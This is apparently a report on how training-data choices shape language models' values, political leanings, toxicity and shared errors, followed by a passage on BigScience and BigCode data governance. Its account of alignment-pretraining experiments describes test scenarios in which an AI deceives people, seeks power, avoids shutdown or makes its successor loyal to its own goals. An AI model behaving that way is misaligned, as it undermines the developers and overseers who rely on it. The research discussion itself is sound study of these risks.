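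A model's labels can be accurate on average and still be a poor substitute for labels from a group of people. In 120 test comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o judge scored 86% against their own labels on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. Differences among ten people's ratings of a joke show that it is contested, but ten ratings from GPT-4o all come from the same training, and any bias in that training can affect every label in the dataset.

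Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by having several models judge AILuminate's test responses together, partly because a single judge might favour its own developer's systems. They used human ratings to check a small share of the verdicts. MLCommons keeps the judges' identities secret so that developers can't use the same models to game the test, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whose standards the judges learned.

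OpenAssistant's organisers tried to keep model judgements out of the dataset. They banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that some generated text probably remained. Rankings would be harder to check, because a volunteer who asked ChatGPT which reply was better would submit only an order, which contains no phrases to search for.

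## How data choices change a model's values

Two models can learn from the same preference data and still favour different things. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on identical preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Researchers had both models score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Since the preference data was the same, the difference must come from the text Gemma and Llama had already learned from, or from other choices Google and Meta made when they built them.

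### Measuring a model's values

The experiments described here measure language models' behaviour, and do not establish whether a model has values in the sense that a person does. The simplest behaviour to measure is a stated position. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues gave models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the researchers used six versions of each statement and 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They combined the answers into a score for each policy, from 1 (consistent support) to −1 (consistent opposition). A score near 0 means that the model's answers were inconsistent.

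People rarely ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a statement, so other researchers classify models' answers to open questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92%.

In a scenario test, a model chooses what to do instead of stating an opinion. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In one, an AI system designing its own successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. One of the two options is always "misaligned", meaning that it involves deceiving people, gaining power, avoiding shutdown or something similar. To check the test, the researchers gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2,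 which picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time under ordinary instructions and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures whether a model favours plainly bad options, but it does not measure what the model would do over a long task with real tools.

Researchers can run all these tests on a base model, which has only been through pretraining, or on a finished model after post-training. Results from the finished model matter more to users, because hardly anyone talks to a base model.

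### Adding and removing text about AI

Training corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on such text, and then told that it is an AI, behaves like the AIs the text describes.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DataComp-LM, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final midtraining stage. For the unfiltered comparison, they started from a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for their work on biological threats. For the filtered model, they removed documents discussing AI, using a blocklist compiled by hand. The list removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that contained both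 a term like "robot" and a negative word like "dangerous". The team wanted the list to catch all 230 documents about misaligned or hostile machines in a test set while removing less than 10% of the corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

Like C4's word list, this one ignores context. It flagged a news report on a public meeting about military ethics, and it probably removed pages about electrical transformers. The team replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed.

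Other models trained on the unfiltered text plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these as news articles, lectures, research papers and stories. Each describes an AI in a situation like one of the test scenarios. In one set the AI takes the aligned action, and in the other it takes the misaligned one. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

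| Change to the training data | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

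The last column shows scores on the main set of questions when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the unfiltered model scored 35% and the one with well-behaved AI added throughout scored 13%.

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Once the good examples were in, filtering lowered the base model's rate only from 9% to 4%, and the rate after post-training only from 9% to 7%. This matters for anyone who maintains a pool, because a blocklist that removes a tenth of a corpus also removes useful text, whereas the extra documents left the existing corpus intact. However, the models trained on the extra documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

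The result for filtering alone is less certain. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% was close to that, and this model was also the most likely to pick an answer by its position. Some of the gap between its score and the filtered model's 31% may therefore reflect trouble with the format rather than a worse disposition. Chance differences between runs may also contribute, because the team had the budget for only one training run per condition. Neither problem casts doubt on the fall to 9%, or on the rise to 67% when documents about misaligned AI came late.

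It is harder to judge how widely the effect generalises. The researchers wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each type for every question in the main set and none for the held-out questions, which were based on a textbook. The improvement on the held-out questions shows that the model had learned more than answers to particular scenarios. But Claude wrote both sets of questions, and both concern the same risks. On a standard personality test, the models differed little in traits such as openness and agreeableness. The benefit was much smaller when the team replaced the targeted documents with novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion. The documents also didn't protect models from the known effects of further training on bad medical or financial advice. After that training, every model became broadly misaligned, including those that had started with the lowest rates of misalignment.

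*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a similar method to instil compassion and reports that documents are especially effective for this. The project lacked the computing power for a clean comparison with ordinary post-training.

The model that had read about misaligned AI throughout its training made misaligned choices 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. If models simply imitated what they read about AI, it should have done worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, because it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model that saw the same kind of documents only in midtraining finished at 42%, worse than the unfiltered one. Timing evidently matters, but nobody has explained why. For now, the experiment gives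 no reliable rule for predicting how a finished model will behave from the amount of bad behaviour in its pretraining data.

### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that people who filter toxic text out of a corpus may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at identifying it. Later fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices but did not eliminate them.

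Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding toxic text back into training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the total. Base models trained on more 4chan posts were better at distinguishing toxic statements from harmless ones. They also generated more toxic text as the 4chan share increased, up to a share of 20%.

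The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Prompting means telling the model to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on good example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering alters the model's internal activity while it writes, pushing it away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of text the models wrote in response to prompts from a test called ToxiGen.

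| Method | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Prompting | 32 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |

With every method, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the model trained without it, although the difference was very small with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit faded when 4chan made up more than 10% to 15% of the data.

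Li and colleagues explain this by the way models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of a concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|

where v(i) is the concept's direction, with length 1, and the maximum runs over all other concepts j. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with, say, descriptions of injury, then pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it most of the way away from describing injuries. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to store, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and it became less so as the researchers added examples. A corpus with almost no toxic text may therefore produce a model whose idea of toxicity is too blurred to remove cleanly.

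The toy model makes this explanation plausible, but the researchers did not measure entanglement in the larger models. They showed that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from a model's internal activity slightly more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data. The models were also tiny by current standards and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and the researchers used an automatic scorer, Perspective API, to judge toxicity. Li and colleagues call their answer to whether toxic text should be filtered "definitive", which is too strong. They showed that a cleaner corpus doesn't always produce a cleaner model after post-training, but this doesn't establish that a steward should add 4chan data to a pool. Some developers who use the pool will do little post-training, and their models would be more toxic.

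This complicates the case for the toxicity filters that pools such as Dolma use. The best cut-off seems to depend on what post-training each developer will apply, which the builders of a pool don't know when they choose the cut-off.

### Political leaning

Many studies have found that chatbots lean to the left. Filters remove a lot of text from training data, so the choices of the people who wrote them are one possible cause. Ceron and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether the corpora lean politically and whether their leanings differ.

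Researchers chose three model families because their training data barely overlaps. They sampled documents from each family's data and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents were not about politics.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
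| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT (post-training) | Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO (post-training) | Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a test set of news articles. A separate count based only on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning material in the three pretraining and midtraining sets where such a count was possible. Political documents were rarer in the post-training sets (about 2.5%, against 5.4% in the other four sets), but the imbalance among them was greater.

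The researchers also scored each corpus on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. If 75 documents support more welfare spending and 25 oppose it, the corpus scores (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5. They then compared each corpus's scores with those of the model trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because Pythia gave so many unusable answers.

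Each comparison has only eight points, so even the high correlations are imprecise. Falcon's was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. A more basic problem is that the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's stances would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it learned from. The correlation would appear if models pick up their politics from their data, but it would also appear if something else pushed all the models in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues call the link "associative rather than causal".

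All six datasets lean the same way on all eight issues, even though different teams built them with different sources and rules. This is evidence against the idea that a team's choice of filter decides whether a model leans left or right. A developer who wanted a right-leaning model could not get one by switching from Dolma to RefinedWeb.

Filters may still affect how strongly a corpus leans. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated corpora, differed from the two Olmo datasets in the strength of their stances on foreign and economic policy. The comparison also can't rule out an effect that all the filters share. If every team's rules favoured the same kind of writing, they would make every corpus lean the same way. Testing for this would require making the same measurements on the raw archive.

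An experiment on Chinese state media provides the causal evidence that these correlations lack. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

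For comparison, the researchers used unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web text. Both also made the model more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on random web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". The size of the effect may be different in larger models, since Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining.

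Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a shared open corpus derived from Common Crawl, share long passages with state-coordinated news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites copy the articles, so a steward who blocked every official site would keep most of the government's text. Government text can become this common without any filter that favours it, because the state supplies a large amount of free text, its censors remove criticism, and the pipeline treats all pages alike.

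Commercial models behave as this account predicts. In a study by Waight and colleagues, nine annotators compared the models' Chinese and English answers about China without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answers more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Developers do not disclose enough about their training data for anyone to prove the cause.

### Does post-training outweigh pretraining?

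The contents of a web corpus may matter less because developers later train the model again on data they have chosen more carefully. Bhatia and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. Training on WildChat raised the probability that a small Llama model would take a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca became no more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The researchers suggest that WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides.

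Preference training on UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 rated, changed the models' stances much less. The probability of a given stance usually moved by less than 0.2, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took almost the same stance, so the models had little to learn from the choice between them. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, preference training did change the models' stances.

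Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, went further and controlled the mixture of opinions exactly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained models on sets in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers came from the first group. To score a model, they counted its matches with each group's majority:

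agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model matches Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10. Its agreement with Democrats is 0.9, so it has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. All five training sequences the researchers tried amplified the majority when models answered directly. Letting the models reason before answering brought the scores closer to the actual mix of training answers.

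In one series, supervised fine-tuning alone produced Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the data mixture. Post-training could replace whatever leaning the base model started with. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set also brought a partisan model back to the middle. With DPO, however, a balanced set left partisan models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle.

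These experiments show that post-training can override pretraining on subjects it covers. When Liu and colleagues tested their models on questions that had not appeared in training in any wording, the models still moved towards the majority in the data, but less than on questions the training had covered.

Christian and colleagues show that differences between base models can persist after training on a large amount of preference data. They trained pairs of reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. At first the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement much higher than the Gemma versions did, and the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many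 comparisons. The gap also remained wide in another pair, which other researchers had trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons.

This is good evidence that raters are not the only influence on what a reward model rewards, but weaker evidence about data curation. Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their corpora, and the researchers started from versions that Meta and Google had already post-trained. They found the same contrast in the earlier, pretrained-only versions, which suggests that it begins in pretraining. But they could not say which documents or filters caused it, since neither company has published its corpus. The tests also use single words, which are very different from the advice that a chatbot gives.

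The two sides of the dispute are partly describing different cases. Post-training dominates when its data deal directly with the subject and favour one answer. Otherwise, more of pretraining's effect remains, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Their post-training included safety examples, but these mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the tests concerned deception and power-seeking. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary finished model trained without any special documents about AI, scored 8% on the same test, slightly better than the 9% of their best unfiltered model. Better ordinary training might therefore achieve as much as the documents did. The experiment doesn't show whether the documents would still help a model trained that way, and the leading laboratories use more extensive post-training than Tice and colleagues could.

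If post-training ultimately determines how a model handles contested subjects, influence shifts from the people who maintain web archives to those who compile the conversations and ratings used in post-training. Many developers also use the same conversations and ratings. The post-training mix that Tice and colleagues took from Olmo 3 includes WildChat, OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback. Ceron and colleagues found the most politically lopsided material in Olmo 3's post-training data, not in its web text.

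### Choices with a demonstrated effect

To show that a curation choice changed a model's behaviour, an experiment must change the data and hold the rest of the training constant. Such experiments provide strong evidence that behaviour changes after adding documents about how AI systems behave, adding state-scripted news, or changing the mixture of opinions in post-training data. The evidence is also strong for removing text about biological weapons, though that removes knowledge rather than a value. There is good evidence that adding toxic text makes small models easier to detoxify, but this has not been tested on large ones. The evidence for removing discussion of AI comes from a single comparison with an unreliable baseline.

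In most of these experiments, researchers added text, and adding it late in training was often enough. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents from about 500 million tokens added in midtraining, a tenth of what they used when they added documents throughout. They estimate that generating a billion such tokens cost about $500. A developer can do this without the agreement of the pool's maintainers, and the model's users would have no way of knowing unless the developer disclosed it.

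There is much less evidence about how the everyday choices of stewards of shared pools affect a model's values. None of these studies compared the political stances of models trained with and without C4's word list, FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier or the news sites that now refuse crawlers. Such filters clearly change whose writing a corpus contains, but it is unknown whether they also change what a finished model supports or opposes. The similarity of Ceron and colleagues' corpora suggests that any effect on political direction is small. Several organisations that publish these corpora could afford to run the experiment, since each of Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 to train, including post-training.

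## Whether models trained on the same data share the same faults

If a company writes a bad rule for its own training data, people can turn to a competitor whose models lack the fault. The same rule in a shared pool may affect every model built on it. Suppose a filter removes most text in a certain dialect, and several employers screen job applications with models trained on what remains. If all the models misjudge applicants who write in that dialect, someone wrongly rejected by one employer may be rejected by the others too.

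Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when firms competing for the same candidates all use the same algorithm, it can hurt even the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea in *Picking on the Same Person* to different systems that share components such as training data.

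### The odds for someone who applies again

Suppose two systems each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, both refuse 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the errors tend to fall on the same people, the figure is higher. For two systems with error rate p and error correlation ρ, it is

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

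| Error correlation | Both systems wrong | Second wrong if the first was | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

If the correlation between the two systems' errors is 0.5, an applicant whom the first system wrongly refused has a 55% chance of being wrongly refused by the second, compared with 10% if the errors are independent. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the two systems make 200 wrong refusals whatever the correlation, but a higher correlation concentrates them on fewer people. An auditor who checked each system separately would miss this difference because each system's error rate would still be 10%.

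### Experiments that vary the data

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing data makes models fail the same people. They trained small models to predict different facts about the same individuals, such as whether someone in a US census survey had a job or health insurance. In one setup all the models learned from the same records, and in the other each learned from its own random selection from the same dataset. They then divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. In the example above, this ratio would be 5.5% divided by 1%, or 5.5.

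Using the same records generally raised the ratio but hardly changed the average error rates. In some cases the ratio stayed the same or fell, and the gap between the setups closed as the training sets grew.

That last result doesn't show that sharing is harmless at the scale of a web corpus, because the experiment varied only which records the models had in common. Both setups drew on a dataset compiled under the same rules. If a steward has removed a group's writing from a pool, two developers who take different random samples from it will both lack that writing.

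Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse gaps in shared training data mathematically. A random sample of training examples, like a small panel of raters, can miss a minority entirely. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the group is missing, every model trained on the sample may reject the group's qualified members, and retraining on the same data won't help. Collecting more data fixes a gap that arose by chance, but not one caused by a filter, because a larger sample from the filtered pool will have the same gap.

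Training models on the same large and varied dataset may even reduce the failures they have in common. Bommasani and colleagues also trained image models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models that learned only from those photographs shared more failures than models that started from CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on a much larger collection. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the broader data kept the models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

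### Errors in different companies' models

Evidence about larger models comes from comparing finished products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

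The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 language models rated real résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates, since every firm was filling the same kind of job.

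In another simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. Those who were hired did better under the shared model, because the applicants it ranked highly received several offers and could choose among them. The number of jobs was fixed, so the shared model mainly changed who benefited.

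Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared probability forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models might have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation barely changed.

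These correlations are less striking than they look, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half the questions end in yes, and two people write down unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.04, so the errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The three models forecast better than chance, so the correlation expected from independent errors is lower for them, but still well above zero. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which come from earlier research and not from these questions.

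All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common fault. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes of the models' resemblance, but could not separate their effects. Kim and colleagues could not isolate the effect of data either, because they had no measure of how much two models' training sets overlapped. Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced.

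### What counts as too much agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that agreement between models is excessive only relative to a baseline, which researchers have to choose. Garg and Raghavan had each co-written earlier papers warning of monoculture. The paper's main example is that some cases are harder than others. If a fifth of cases are hard, and two models each get half of those wrong and all the others right, each errs on 10% of cases. Even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, both err on 5% of all cases, five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall error rates.

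To allow for this, Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a formula from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as an item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as difficult. With this baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

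But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Adding other companies' models revealed the correlation. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the Stanford data cannot show whether its models are independent or all alike. They think the Hugging Face data contain some monoculture, because the models cluster more by who built them than by which subjects they are good at.

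If a filter has removed a dialect from the shared pool, applicants who write in it become hard cases for every model trained on that pool. A baseline that adjusts for difficulty would then treat their repeated rejection as normal. The adjusted rate of joint errors is useful for finding out why models agree, but an applicant's chances at a second firm should be estimated from the unadjusted rate, whatever the cause of the errors.

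Estimates of how similarly models write also depend on the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) scored the similarity of answers to open-ended prompts. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs answering the same prompt scored above 0.8, while answers to different prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) instead used a baseline of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

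Neither paper has a human baseline. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey of people but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Similarity from post-training

A base model and its finished version have the same pretraining data, so any difference between them must come from later training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and reports that the base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 distinct groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the finished model.

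Narrowing each model's answers makes different companies' models more alike only if the answers narrow in the same direction. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) found in *Narrowing the Horizon* that they do. They asked base and finished models from eight open families for solutions to climate change. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the larger finished models than for the small base models. After post-training, models also mentioned alternative economic systems and social or political change less often. In a similar test on poverty and homelessness, they mentioned universal basic income more often and landlord reform less often.

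Post-training may partly bring out preferences that models already have. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave three base models the opening of a chatbot's reply ("Sure! Happy to help") and had them complete metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 usually compared it to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Without the opening, the answers were more varied.

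The team also tried to change these preferences through fine-tuning. After one training example comparing time to a sandwich, Llama still favoured comparing it to a river, and it switched to the sandwich only after five to seven copies of the example. These experiments covered only five topics, and the researchers did not trace the preferences to particular pretraining documents. Their preliminary analysis found that frequency in the corpus alone did not predict which metaphors a model would favour.

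Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, offer further evidence that pretraining matters. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets and tested the resulting models for 32 biases known from human psychology, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But the two bases differed in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show that the data was responsible.

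### How much shared pools explain

Nobody can yet say what percentage of models' shared faults comes from shared data pools. A researcher could measure this by training several copies of one model on each of two pools that differ in a single filter, then checking whether copies from the same pool share more mistakes than copies from different pools. None of these studies did this with large language models.

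Shared pools are probably one of several causes of the general resemblance between leading models. Post-training moves models towards the same answers, and many models fail on hard questions whatever data they learned from. Some of the similarity from post-training may also come from shared data, since developers reuse ratings that one company's model produced. Separately compiled web corpora can also be very similar, as the political comparison of corpora showed. If developers stopped sharing pools but kept drawing on the same web, their models would probably still have many faults in common.

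There is more reason to blame a pool when its rules remove almost all text on a subject or in a certain style. Developers who rely on that pool will then have the same gap in their training data unless they find the missing text elsewhere, and changing the rule could improve all their future models.

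## How consortia make decisions about data

A rule about what goes into a shared pool of training data can leave the same gap in every model built on it, so whoever can change the rule has a lot of influence. In principle, a consortium spreads that influence among its participants. The two best-documented examples are BigScience and BigCode. BigScience built the multilingual corpus ROOTS and trained the language model BLOOM on it in 2021 and 2022. BigCode began publishing The Stack, a collection of computer code, in 2022. Hugging Face helped start BigScience with the bodies that run a French public supercomputer, and BigCode with the software company ServiceNow.

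| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Anyone, after a first round of 200 to 300 invitations | People with a research background and time to commit |
| Who proposed rules | About 30 working groups | Working groups and task forces |
| Who settled disputes | The groups, by consensus, with final authority at Hugging Face | A steering committee led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face |
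| Who paid | The French state for computing, Hugging Face for staff | ServiceNow and Hugging Face |
| Who hosted the data | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Who could leave with a copy | Approved researchers, or for a large subset, anyone who accepted the ethical charter | Anyone who accepted the terms of use, but only for the filtered data |

### What BigScience planned and what it built

BigScience's data governance group wanted something between keeping the corpus private and letting anyone download it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a network of organisations with different roles. Suppose a Kenyan newspaper wants researchers to use its archive. As the provider, it would license the archive to a host, such as a library in the region, which would store the text and control access to it. BigScience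 called providers and hosts the data's custodians. The newspaper's journalists and the people named in its articles would be rights holders, who could ask the host to remove text. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the archive would sign a separate agreement with the host to follow the newspaper's conditions and not pass the data on. Lawyers and advocacy groups would advise. Representatives of all these groups would meet in a data stewardship organisation, which would supply standard licences and help hosts combine different providers' conditions.

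The design deliberately limited copying. If the host deleted an article at someone's request, agreements with model builders could require them to fetch a fresh version of the data, but copies that others had freely downloaded would still contain the article. Hosts would be local because a Kenyan library would probably understand a Kenyan request, and the law behind it, better than a company in New York would.

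The stewardship organisation was the least developed part of BigScience's plan. Working slides from BigScience still list as open questions who would make the organisation's decisions, how, and who would be liable if something went wrong. *Data Governance*, BigScience's page for recruiting custodians, asks hosts to serve data for at least a year but leaves open how people would get their text removed.

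BigScience carried out only part of the plan for ROOTS. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project made explicit agreements with custodians, documented its sources and gave researchers access to parts of the data for particular purposes. In June 2022, Jernite, Pai and colleagues wrote in *Social Context of LLMs* that they were still building the organisation that would manage access after the project ended. The following year, Piktus and colleagues reported that the governance structure had operated only while the workshop lasted. By then, researchers who wanted the full corpus applied through Hugging Face's platform rather than through the planned network of regional hosts.

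Time and money explain much of the shortfall. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, say that the rules for governing data should have come before the search for sources, but the groups had to work in parallel because of when the supercomputer was available. BigScience also never became a legal entity, because setting one up would have taken too long. Without one, employees of technology companies could join more easily as individuals, but the project could not pay contributors or buy licences, and some companies' legal departments were wary of an informal collaboration.

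### Where BigScience's participants had influence

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) reports that participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text in ROOTS. At public events, speakers of different languages added datasets, newspapers and websites to a catalogue. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a corpus derived from Common Crawl. BigScience used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters' cut-offs.

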